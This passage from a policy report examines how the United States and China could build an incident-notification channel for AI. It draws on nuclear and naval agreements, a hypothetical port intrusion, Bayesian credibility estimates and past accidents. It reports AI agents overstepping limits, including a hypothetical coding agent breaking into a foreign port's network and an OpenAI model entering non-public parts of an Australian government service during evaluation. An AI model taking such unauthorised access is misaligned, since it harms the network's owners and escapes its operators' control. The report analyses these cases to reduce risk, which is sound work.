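The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the best starting point for an agreement on AI that civilians and armed forces share. It requires a government to report an accident that affects or could affect another country, and governments accepted it quickly because it didn't cover their weapons. A similar AI agreement could require governments to report when a commercial AI agent breaks into a foreign network, and let each government decide whether to report incidents involving military systems.

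However, a reactor accident and a weapons accident usually look different, while an intrusion by a commercial AI agent may look the same as one by a navy's copy of the same agent. If states had to report only civilian incidents, the other side would take silence as a sign that the armed forces were involved. A government could also report a failed military operation as a company's mistake, since it would have to report only civilian incidents.

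A duty to give notice that depended only on the event would avoid the first of these problems. A government would have to notify the other whenever an AI system run from its territory had done something unintended in the other country that might be mistaken for an attack. It could decline to say who was running the system. The duty would not cover deliberate spying, because no government would report its own. A government could still send a false notice, so the recipient would have to check it against its own evidence.

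The other agreements have useful features. The 1971 right to ask would suit AI incidents because the victim will often notice first. The duty to stop whatever has gone wrong would suit them too. The annual naval reviews gave people who knew the work a regular occasion to discuss mistakes. The maritime consultations are more of a warning, because a yearly meeting is little help in an emergency. China also cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An emergency line should be separate from any meeting that a government might want to cancel.

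### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report adapted the 1972 agreement to AI by proposing an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems that operate by themselves, especially at sea and in the air. It would set rules for how these systems behave near another country's forces. It could also include notice before a state sends them into disputed areas, consultation between the two militaries, and perhaps a hotline.

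The proposal's main advantage is that a rival can check compliance without seeing any software. A captain can't inspect a drone boat's code but can see whether the boat keeps its distance. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. For example, a country might declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If every navy did the same, none would have a reason to start shooting.

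They acknowledged that such rules can fail. Under the old law of war at sea, a warship had to stop a merchant vessel and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink, so the rules collapsed in the First World War. A new agreement would come under the same strain if an autonomous craft lost most of its value by obeying it.

In the port case, this agreement could have led A to send B the plan for the fleet's exercise, including the turn at 05:00, and B's analysts would have had one less reason to suspect the navy. It would not have helped with the cranes, because it was meant for military craft, and a coding agent in a port's network has no hull or markings to observe. An incident channel for shared AI would have to cover ordinary commercial software too.

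### How the United States and China reached an agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

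That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already had its own reasons for that policy, so they mainly negotiated when and how to announce it. The statement created no way for one side to tell the other that an AI system had gone wrong.

The two governments then had no formal talks on AI risk until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander credit Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos that April with restarting the effort. No Chinese institution was among those given access to the model, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request.

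President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Asked afterwards what guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). On 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no agenda.

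Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Chinese scholars were already asking for something closer to an incident channel. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, summarises their views from the week of the visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports. Neither scholar speaks for the Chinese government, but their articles suggest that the idea had some support in China as well as in the United States.

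The trade negotiators took charge of the preparations because, according to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters, they were already in frequent and stable contact. In July, Quartz (2026), also citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American side. He worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

The agreement became public only after the summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that Friday night, the White House published a fact sheet that included both a dialogue and a channel, and the Chinese statement followed on Saturday.

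### Two versions of the September agreement

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| The dialogue | On "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
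| The channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next round of talks | By November | In November |

The two versions match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides agreed to use Trump's new term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and Chinese statements have kept using "AI".

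This may be only a courtesy to Trump, since the White House seems to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. If an American official read "SI incidents" that way, the United States would see no reason to use the channel for a break-in by an ordinary coding agent, but China would still expect a call.

China's foreign ministry also announced in September that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The ministry listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel and gave few details of either.

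### The Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to move the dialogue forward.

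Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The account mentions neither the incident channel nor the round of AI talks due that month. Such summaries leave out a great deal, so the omission is not evidence that either side has dropped the channel, but the meeting produced no public sign of a working one.

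The setting was not ideal either, as there was new friction over American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have not settled

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, that no public statement specified who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but companies and port authorities can't prepare for a procedure they haven't seen.

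The same article mentions an incident that is a good test of the threshold. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the lack of injuries and the fairly mundane data suggest that Washington would not have had to call Beijing. But an American company's software would have broken into a Chinese government network, and Chinese officials would very much have wanted to know why.

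It is also unclear which government should report an incident. Bessent spoke of each government giving notice about "its" models, which could mean models developed in the country or models run there. The difference matters for open-weight models. If an American firm downloads a Chinese model and the model hacks a company in China, the developer will know nothing about it. The duty to report would work better if it fell on the state where the operator is, because the operator has the records.

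The largest gap concerns military incidents. The published wording of the AI channel neither includes nor excludes them, and the military memorandum may cover some. An event like the one in the port could be left without a clear channel, because B would want to ask A's government about a commercial program and A's navy about its ships in the same call. The simplest remedy would be to let either line accept any message and require its staff to pass it on.

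### The Godek and Elmgren proposal

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offered a more complete design in September 2026, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

1. developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
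3. establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents; and
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The order is sensible, since the two governments can hardly notify each other of "incidents" until they agree what the word covers. But the definitions could take years if diplomats tried to finish them first. A list of ten example events, each marked "call" or "don't call", would be enough to start with and could include the Australian case.

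A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee separate subgroups for military and non-military matters. The two countries would introduce this structure in phases. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would take part, which should prevent another mismatch like the one in Geneva. Incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone straying too close to a ship, would be handled through existing defence channels, including the maritime consultations and the defence telephone link.

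Dividing the work this way assigns each subject to people who understand it, such as naval officers for ship behavior and a cloud company's engineers for server logs. It also lets civilian talks continue if the military ones break down, as they have before. The division is less suited to the first hour of an incident, when the victim may not yet know whether the system was civilian or military. The coordinating group should therefore run a single desk for first calls and let the subgroups take over once the facts are clearer.

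### Choices in designing the channel

The desk needs staff who are on duty at all hours, can reach both companies and the armed forces, and may send a first notice without waiting for a minister's approval. The US Treasury has led the talks, but a finance ministry is an odd place for an emergency desk. Since 1988, the State Department has run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose staff exchange treaty notices with Moscow around the clock.

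In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents as well. They also connected their technical response teams and set up a telephone line between senior security officials. Engineers, duty officers and political advisers each had a counterpart to contact. A US-China channel could use the same three-level arrangement.

The threshold from the previous section would suffice for outgoing notices. It covers any event with effects abroad that the other government could take for an attack. The channel should also accept questions. In the port case, B's cyber centre found the agent's name at 04:00, when A's government knew nothing about the incident. If B had asked A about it then, A's duty officer would have telephoned the developer, whose monitoring software had just flagged the same account.

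The Cold War texts required notice "immediately", and the 1986 convention says "forthwith". Neither word helps an official who is wondering whether to wait for one more fact. A workable timetable for AI might require:

- an acknowledgement within ten minutes of any message;
- a first notice within an hour of suspecting an incident;
- an answer to any question within an hour, even if it is only "we don't know yet"; and
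- an update at least every three hours until the system has stopped.

A state that sends a notice should then stop the system, keep the records and put its engineers in touch with the victim's. It is harder to say what the recipient should do in return. A might ask B to promise to send a message before acting against any computers in A. Such a promise would have given A a chance to explain, before 09:00, that hospitals depended on the data centre B was about to attack. But B would lose the advantage of surprise, and no government will give up its right to defend itself. Rivals would probably sign nothing stronger than a promise to consult "where time allows".

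Lawyers will worry that giving notice amounts to admitting liability. Under international law, a state isn't automatically responsible for what a private company does, though it may be at fault if it knew of the harm and did nothing to stop it. The agreement can specify that a notice is not an admission of fault, and that neither government may use the act of giving notice as evidence against the other. The agreement shouldn't cancel the victim's claim, which can rest on server logs and other evidence.

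Governments have settled such claims without agreeing who was to blame. In 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without accepting liability.

### Drafting the notices for the port case

Suppose A and B had a channel of this kind. At 04:00 the developer's employee looks up the flagged connection instead of filing it as a routine fault. By 04:15 the employee suspects a break-in and phones A's duty officer. The duty officer calls the navy and sends B the first notice at 05:15, an hour after the first suspicion. A fuller message follows at 08:00.

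| | First notice, 05:15 | Follow-up, 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent working for a commercial customer in A entered B's port network at about 01:00. A knows of no permission for this | A user asked the agent to restore a feed of docking times. It got in through a flaw in the login page, changed one setting and restarted a server |
| Evidence B can check | The agent's name, the address it connected from and the times | A full list of the agent's actions, sent directly to B's cyber centre |
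| Government role | A has found no sign that any public body ordered this, and is still checking | No public body ordered it. The navy uses the same agent but has checked its own copy, which has no outside connection |
| Ships | The fleet's 05:00 turn was part of an exercise planned weeks ago | The fleet's planned movements for the next 12 hours |
| Action by A | The developer will cut the connection at 05:30 unless B asks it to wait | The developer cut the connection at 05:30, suspended the account and is looking for similar cases |
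| Request to B | Keep all logs and reply on this line | Reverse the setting, restart the server and repair the login page |
| Not yet known | How the agent got in, and whether it entered other networks | Why the developer's filter failed |
| Next message | By 08:00 | Written report within three days; joint review within 30 |

Both messages would include the sentence about liability and leave out the customer's name and the data centre's address. The follow-up describes the flaw because the port needs that description to repair its login page, but A should send the description only to B's engineers.

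Announcing the cut-off time matters because it lets B know beforehand when the connection will end and watch it happen. Without a notice, the intruder's disappearance looked as though A had called off an operation.

The row for what A does not know is just as important. The first notice reports only what the duty officer has learned so far, even though a tired official will be tempted to write that the armed forces were not involved. That statement would be correct in this case, but if the navy's check had later found a problem, B would have had reason to distrust every later message.

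B's defence minister would have had both the notice and the AI tool's report of a likely naval attack five minutes before the cabinet met at 05:20. The cabinet could at least have considered two explanations, though it might not have believed A's.

### Whether talks could backfire

Some supporters of talks think a crisis channel is too ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander argued in July 2026 that a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably hope for at that stage. They wanted technical experts to compare their methods for testing models, with no bargaining or binding commitments, until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. They feared that an overloaded agenda would make the whole dialogue fail. The governments did agree to a channel in September, but not to any red lines.

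MacCarthy and Schonander's view is closer to the Godek and Elmgren plan than it looks. They would allow a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens, which amounts to a simple incident channel without the plan's definitions and reviews.

A tougher objection is that talks can leave a country worse off than staying silent. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged several ways this might happen. A country that trusts an agreement may relax its guard while its rival cheats, and they thought democracies were more exposed because they tend to keep their agreements. Sharing good methods for testing AI could help a rival field more reliable weapons. They also noted that the United States, China and Russia do not clearly have shared interests in cyberspace, where many AI incidents will occur.

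Cai, a Chinese expert who favours exchanging incident reports, warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone, and that AI security should not become an excuse to treat civilian AI as a military matter. If American officials used the channel to demand details about Chinese companies, Beijing would have good reason to stop answering.

The channel itself also creates a danger. Without one, B can infer very little from A's silence during an incident, but once A has promised to call, B may take silence as proof of guilt, even if A hasn't noticed the problem. Either government might also suspend the channel during a trade dispute, because the officials who negotiate tariffs also handle the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

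Godek and Elmgren reply that Washington and Beijing have kept up dialogues on shared risks when the meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides got something practical out of them. The maritime record supports this only in part. The two countries' maritime consultations have lasted for more than 25 years, but with long interruptions, and dangerous encounters continued.

Border agreements between India and China didn't prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but according to the CNAS report, they probably kept the death toll down, because soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required. An incident channel could likewise be worth having if it made a crisis less violent, even if it failed to prevent the crisis.

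Cheating is a weaker objection to an incident channel than to arms control. A country that receives notices doesn't have to give up any weapon or switch off any defence, so a false notice would harm it much less than a broken treaty would. Leaking testing methods through technical exchanges is a real danger, but the two governments could run an emergency desk without those exchanges.

The agreement needs a rule for interpreting silence. It could state that the absence of a notice proves nothing, and that a government that suspects an incident should ask. To protect the desk from trade disputes, the two governments could put it under officials who don't negotiate tariffs and promise to keep it open even if they suspend other talks. China's cancellation of the maritime meetings in 2022 suggests that such a promise might not survive a serious quarrel over Taiwan, when the desk would matter most.

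## Checking whether a warning would be believed and acted on

In the version of the port case with a working channel, A's first notice reaches B at 05:15, five minutes before B's cabinet meets. The notice is accurate, but the cabinet knows that A could have sent almost the same message if it had ordered an attack on the port.

### How far a notice should change B's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much new evidence should change a belief. It needs three numbers here: how likely B thought an accident was before receiving the notice, how often A would send a notice after a real accident, and how often it would send one after a deliberate attack. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

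Suppose B initially thinks there is a 40% chance of an accident and a 60% chance of an attack. It thinks A would send a notice after 80% of accidents, since A would sometimes fail to spot the problem in time, and after 40% of attacks, as a cover story. Over 100 such nights, B would expect 40 accidents, with notices after 32 of them, and 60 attacks, with notices after 24. Of those 56 notices, 32 would follow accidents, so a notice should raise B's estimate of the chance of an accident from 40% to 32/56, or about 57%.

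That is barely above 50%. But suppose each notice must include logs that B can check against its own, and A can fake these convincingly in only 5% of attacks. Then only three of the 60 attacks produce a notice, and B's belief rises to 32/35, or about 91%.

| What B receives | Accident nights (of 40) | Attack nights (of 60) | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice without checkable logs | 32 | 24 | 57% |
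| No notice, when A needs no logs to send one | 8 | 36 | 18% |
| Notice with checkable logs | 32 | 3 | 91% |
| No notice, when A needs logs to send one | 8 | 57 | 12% |

Reducing false notices helps much more than sending more honest ones. If A sent a notice after every accident but could still lie as easily as before, B's belief would reach only 62.5%. The result also depends on B's initial belief. If the two fleets had already exchanged fire, that belief might start at 10%, and a notice would raise it to 64% with logs but only 18% without them.

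The last row of the table shows the drawback of a good channel. Once B expects a notice with logs after most accidents, silence lowers its belief that an incident was an accident from 40% to about 12%. A clause stating that silence proves nothing would not change this calculation, but it is still useful if it commits B to ask before acting.

To see why asking matters, suppose B's leaders think that retaliating against an innocent A would be twice as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. They should wait whenever the chance of an accident is above one in three. Without a channel, B's estimate of that chance stays at 40%, so it always waits, which is a mistake on the 60 nights when the attack is real. With the channel and logs, B waits on the 35 nights when it gets a notice and retaliates on the other 65. It makes only 11 mistakes, but in eight of them it retaliates for an accident that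 A hadn't noticed. If a question from B led A to find and document six of those eight accidents, B would wrongly retaliate on only two nights. Asking would also give a few attackers a second chance to lie, so B should still check the answer.

### What makes a notice costly to fake

A notice is good evidence only if a guilty government would find it harder to send than an innocent one would. Any government can express regret, but five features of a notice are harder to fake. Each also reveals something about an honest sender, so the trade-off between openness and security applies even in an emergency.

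| Feature | Why a guilty sender would struggle | What an honest sender exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Early timing | A warning before B has found the intrusion gives B time to stop it | How quickly A's companies spot faults, and what they monitor |
| Technical records | Times, addresses and commands have to match B's own logs | How the agent works, what the customer wanted, and perhaps a flaw that others could use |
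| Third-party confirmation | An outsider would have to lie too, or fall for the lie | Company and customer records, to someone who might leak them |
| Stopping the system | The attacker gives up its access | How much control A has over the system, which B may expect A to use every time |
| Help with repair | The attacker has to undo its own damage | A's engineering knowledge; B also has to show A part of its network |

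In the port case, the notice at 05:15 came more than two hours after B's port had found the foreign login, so it lost much of the value of an early warning. A notice at 02:00, while the port's staff were still trying the usual repairs, would have been much harder to dismiss as a cover story. This is another reason to telephone first and send the logs afterwards. If A waited for complete logs and so warned B after only half of accidents, B would have to treat silence as less alarming, but it would also get fewer warnings when it needed them.

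Technical records do not always show who an account holder works for. A patient attacker could set up a shipping firm, open an ordinary account and ask the agent to restore a feed of docking times. The logs would be genuine, but they would show only what the agent did and what the account holder typed. Against such an attacker, 5% is probably too low. If A could pass off 20% of attacks as accidents, a notice with logs would raise B's belief to 73% instead of 91%.

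Stopping the system and helping with repairs still work against this attacker, because the cranes start moving again whatever the logs show. But the attacker loses little if it only wanted to stop the port for a few hours, or to find out whether it could.

Experts from both countries have asked for better evidence of this kind. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, a contributor to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, argues that crisis channels need technical ways to distinguish genuine failures from hostile acts. Sun suggests keeping a detailed log of cases in which an AI system's decisions differ sharply from what its users expected. A log that began months before the crisis would be more convincing than one that A produced the same night. Colin Kahl, an American contributor, proposes agreed procedures for verifying text and voice messages, since AI can now imitate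 an official. Without such procedures, B could not be sure that A had sent the notice.

The supplier's civilian status helps when the company can act as a witness. In the port case, the developer has its own records and might lose foreign customers if it lied, and B can check the logs against the public version of the agent.

The same status hurts the developer's credibility when B suspects that the company does what its government tells it. The developer sells to A's navy, so B could reasonably regard it as an interested party. A security firm that B's port already employs, or a cloud company from a third country, would be more credible. Developers might also warn a victim directly. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling for infrastructure operators and governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats.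 But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), a report from the week of the September summit, describes the lack of private-sector involvement as one of the main gaps in the American proposal.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry wrote to embassies in Oslo to announce scientific rocket launches between 15 January and 10 February. The letter gave the launch site, the hours and the areas where each stage would fall. It could not give exact dates, because those depended on scientific conditions. It added that "no reply to this note is necessary".

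On 25 January a large rocket took off from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and Russia's early-warning system identified it as a possible missile. EUCOM, the US military's European command, states that the scientists had notified 30 countries, including Russia, but that nobody told the Russian radar technicians. Alternatively, officials may have registered the notification but not realised that this rocket was much bigger than the hundreds previously launched from the site.

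Writers disagree widely about the danger, as Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) shows. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day, and points out that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. The forces that ran the warning system also had a reason to exaggerate, because they were trying to avoid a takeover by another branch of the armed forces.

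Podvig's version is more convincing, since it rests on how the system worked and explains why others told a more dramatic story. Either way, the notice was honest, early and detailed, but it did not help because the recipient never got it to the people watching the screens. Asking for a reply might have revealed the problem weeks earlier. Russia's own tracking soon showed that the rocket was heading away, which ended the alarm. In the port case, B cannot reassure itself this way, because an intrusion has no trajectory to track.

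### India's stray missile in 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and damaged property but hurt no one. Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India took 48 hours to confirm it (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). A 2005 agreement required both countries to announce ballistic missile tests but did not cover cruise missiles.

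According to Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), which relied on unnamed sources, India did not use the hotline between the two armies' commanders after the accidental launch. Air force officials focused on shutting down their missile systems to prevent another launch. Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Businessworld, an Indian magazine, instead reported that India had used a military hotline immediately, limiting the damage. Pakistan's behaviour fits Bloomberg's account better. In its official reply, *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Pakistan's Press Information Department, 2022), Pakistan asked why India had failed to inform it immediately.

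The explanation also changed. India first blamed a "technical malfunction". In August, an inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The detailed cause came out only two years after the launch, when one of the three was challenging his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The air force told the court that connectors between the missile and its launcher had been left attached, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*.

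None of this came from a joint investigation, although Pakistan's Foreign Ministry had demanded one in *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022) and called an internal inquiry "not sufficient". Kazmi, an analyst at a research institute in Islamabad, concludes from the same court records that the launch was most likely deliberate, partly because a dismissed officer described the missile as a "live weapon". Kazmi argues that a crew on its way to an inspection should have been carrying an inert one. But careless officers would have left a missile live too, so this detail is equally likely after an accident or an attack and should not change anyone's belief about which it was.

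Pakistan had already decided not to fire, so India's notice should not get credit for the peace. It helped that the missile struck no military target and that, as Kimball notes, relations were fairly calm at the time. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's government later told the court the misfire could have led to a warlike situation. The government was defending the dismissals, so it had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was.

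### The Chinese balloon of 2023

On 2 February 2023 people in Montana saw a large white balloon overhead. The next day China's foreign ministry published an explanation, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023). The ministry said the balloon was a civilian airship used for research, mainly on the weather, and that the wind had blown it off course. It also expressed regret. The US Secretary of State postponed a visit to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down.

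CNN (2023) reported that the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart immediately after the shooting, and that China declined. China's defence ministry said it declined because the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", according to The Washington Times (2023).

Washington at first rejected both claims in China's explanation. The Pentagon said someone was steering the balloon. *Beijing and the Balloon*, an analysis from the United States Institute of Peace, still described error as the most plausible of three explanations, ahead of a deliberate mission and sabotage by opponents of the diplomatic visit. Seven months later General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, told CBS News that the balloon had collected no intelligence and that the winds had probably taken it off course. But he still called it a "spy balloon", Taiwan News reported.

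The claim that mattered most in the crisis, that nobody had meant to send the balloon over Montana, was probably true. But China made it only after the balloon was in the news, and together with a claim about civilian ownership that American officials thought was false. In its 5 February statement, *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023), China says it also told Washington privately and repeatedly that the airship was civilian. Repeating a doubtful claim was unlikely to help. A government in A's position would do better to leave out anything about military links that it can't support, even if the omission looks awkward.

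Lim and Kok recall a precedent for the refused call. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In both cases, the calls failed just after the United States had used force and China felt wronged. B would also feel wronged on the morning of the port case. A written notice has an advantage over a call because B can read it without agreeing to talk.

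### What three cases cannot show

None of the three incidents led to a war, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that all three ended peacefully. The incidents are also not a random sample. Historians would probably classify an accident that did start a war under the causes of that war, and governments may have kept quiet about other accidents that ended well.

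These incidents were probably easier to handle than an AI incident would be. Each involved a single object that both sides could see or track. The missile and the rocket came down quickly, and the balloon drifted for days without damaging anything. An AI agent in a port's network can keep acting while officials argue about it. But software leaves records that a missile does not, so an honest government can offer more proof.

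The cases are better evidence about procedures than about the chance of war. One example is enough to show that a notice can reach a foreign ministry but never reach the radar operators, or that a defence minister may refuse a call.

### How experts judge accidents that involve AI

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether AI changes how people react in a crisis. They ran two survey experiments with a sample of American national security experts, comparing the answers of people who were given different versions of a scenario.

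The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. But when a rival's weapon killed American troops by mistake, they thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only humans had operated it.

The first result is mildly encouraging for the port case because it suggests that B's minister might hesitate before acting on the AI tool's report of a naval attack. VCU, a university in Virginia, describes two large simulations by Whyte in which military and policy professionals hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI had authority to make decisions. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis. B's tool is a tactical aid, so the minister may not hesitate at all.

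The second result shows a limit of the Bayesian example, which covers only what B believes. B's cabinet could be 91% sure that the intrusion was an accident and still want to punish A for letting an AI agent loose. If so, the offer to repair the cranes may matter as much as the logs.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to this case. The scenario involved dead soldiers and a weapon, whereas the agent stopped some cranes. The experts were all American, and their answers had no real consequences. AI agents have also become ordinary office tools since 2022, which might make officials more forgiving or more inclined to think a company should have known better.

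AI tools may be no more likely than people to accept that an incident was an accident. In Payne's simulated crises, the models showed the fundamental attribution error, the habit of blaming character rather than circumstances. After one accident, Gemini's output cited the opponent's having gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns as proof that the opponent was "willing to shatter international norms". A ministry that uses a model to assess notices could test for this error beforehand by giving the model notices from both real and staged accidents and checking whether its first assessment ever changes.

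### Whether accepted excuses encourage recklessness

If governments learn that an apology prevents retaliation, they may take less care. They might even attack on purpose and apologise afterwards. Kazmi similarly argues that India could have fired the 2022 missile to see how Pakistan would react, and could then have mistaken Pakistan's restraint for weakness.

A good excuse for incidents could make A careless, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose A's companies would save 10 units a year by skipping safeguards, and that this would raise the yearly chance of a serious incident abroad from 2% to 10%. If each incident costs A 200 units in retaliation and lost trade, skipping the safeguards adds 16 units (8% of 200) to its expected yearly costs. That is more than the 10 units saved, so A keeps the safeguards. If a good excuse halves the cost of an incident to 100 units, the added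 cost is only 8 units, and A saves money by skipping them.

Accepting an excuse can therefore do harm if it removes all the consequences. But B could accept that the intrusion was an accident and still demand compensation. If A had to pay 50 units after each incident, the extra cost of carelessness would rise to 12 units, and the safeguards would be worth keeping again. Compensation works best if A passes the cost on to the developer and its customer, because they decide how carefully to set the agent's limits.

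States that make excuses have usually still faced consequences. India lost a missile worth about 249 million rupees, dismissed three officers and admitted in court to embarrassment. Outsiders cannot tell whether this made its air force more careful, and even if they could, one case would not show that excuses are harmless.

Compensation may not deter an attacker from passing off a deliberate attack as an accident if the attacker gains enough. The main protection is that the excuse becomes less believable each time it is used. If a second agent from A broke into the port a month later, B might put the initial chance of an accident at 10% instead of 40%, and the same notice and logs would raise it to only 64%. After a third break-in, B would probably want to know why A had not fixed the fault. An agreement can ensure that the excuse loses credibility sooner by requiring A to explain after each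 incident what it has changed. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would be well suited to this.

For some attacks, such as a brief intrusion to map a network, an excuse would also serve the attacker well. No rule about notices will deter a state from trying such an attack once, so B would be better protected by repairing the login page.

### Checks an assessor can run

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the notification system is well within both countries' reach but questions whether they will use it effectively. An assessor can look into this before a crisis. Four checks cover most of the failures described above, though governments can make each result look better than it is.

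| Check | What to record | How a government could flatter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drills | Whether the message reached the people who brief the leaders, and what they did with it | Hold every drill on a weekday morning |
| Answer times | The typical time and the slowest cases | Count automatic acknowledgements |
| Share of known incidents notified | Notices sent, divided by incidents that anyone has discovered | Define an incident narrowly |
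| Public and private accounts | Claims that differ, and when each one changed | Reveal as little as possible in both |

**Drills** should follow a message until it reaches the person who must decide how to respond. In 1995, a drill that ended when the embassy in Oslo received the letter would have counted as a success. For the port case, the drill would start with the developer's night-shift employee and measure how long it took for someone to tell B's minister that a commercial accident was possible. Some drills should include a message from an impostor to test whether staff verify it.

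Drills can also replace the invented numbers in the Bayesian example. An assessor could stage 20 accidents and 20 disguised attacks, and have a separate team of analysts judge the notices without knowing which was which. This would show how often honest notices arrive in time and how often false ones succeed. Forty exercises would give only a rough answer. Even if all 20 fakes failed, false notices might still succeed 10% of the time, since at that rate 20 in a row would fail about one time in eight.

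An average is not enough to summarize answer times. Suppose a desk answers ten of twelve test calls in 5 minutes and the other two in three hours. The average is 34 minutes, which is far from the time any call took. The desk usually answers very quickly, but the two slow calls matter more, especially if both came at night or during a public holiday.

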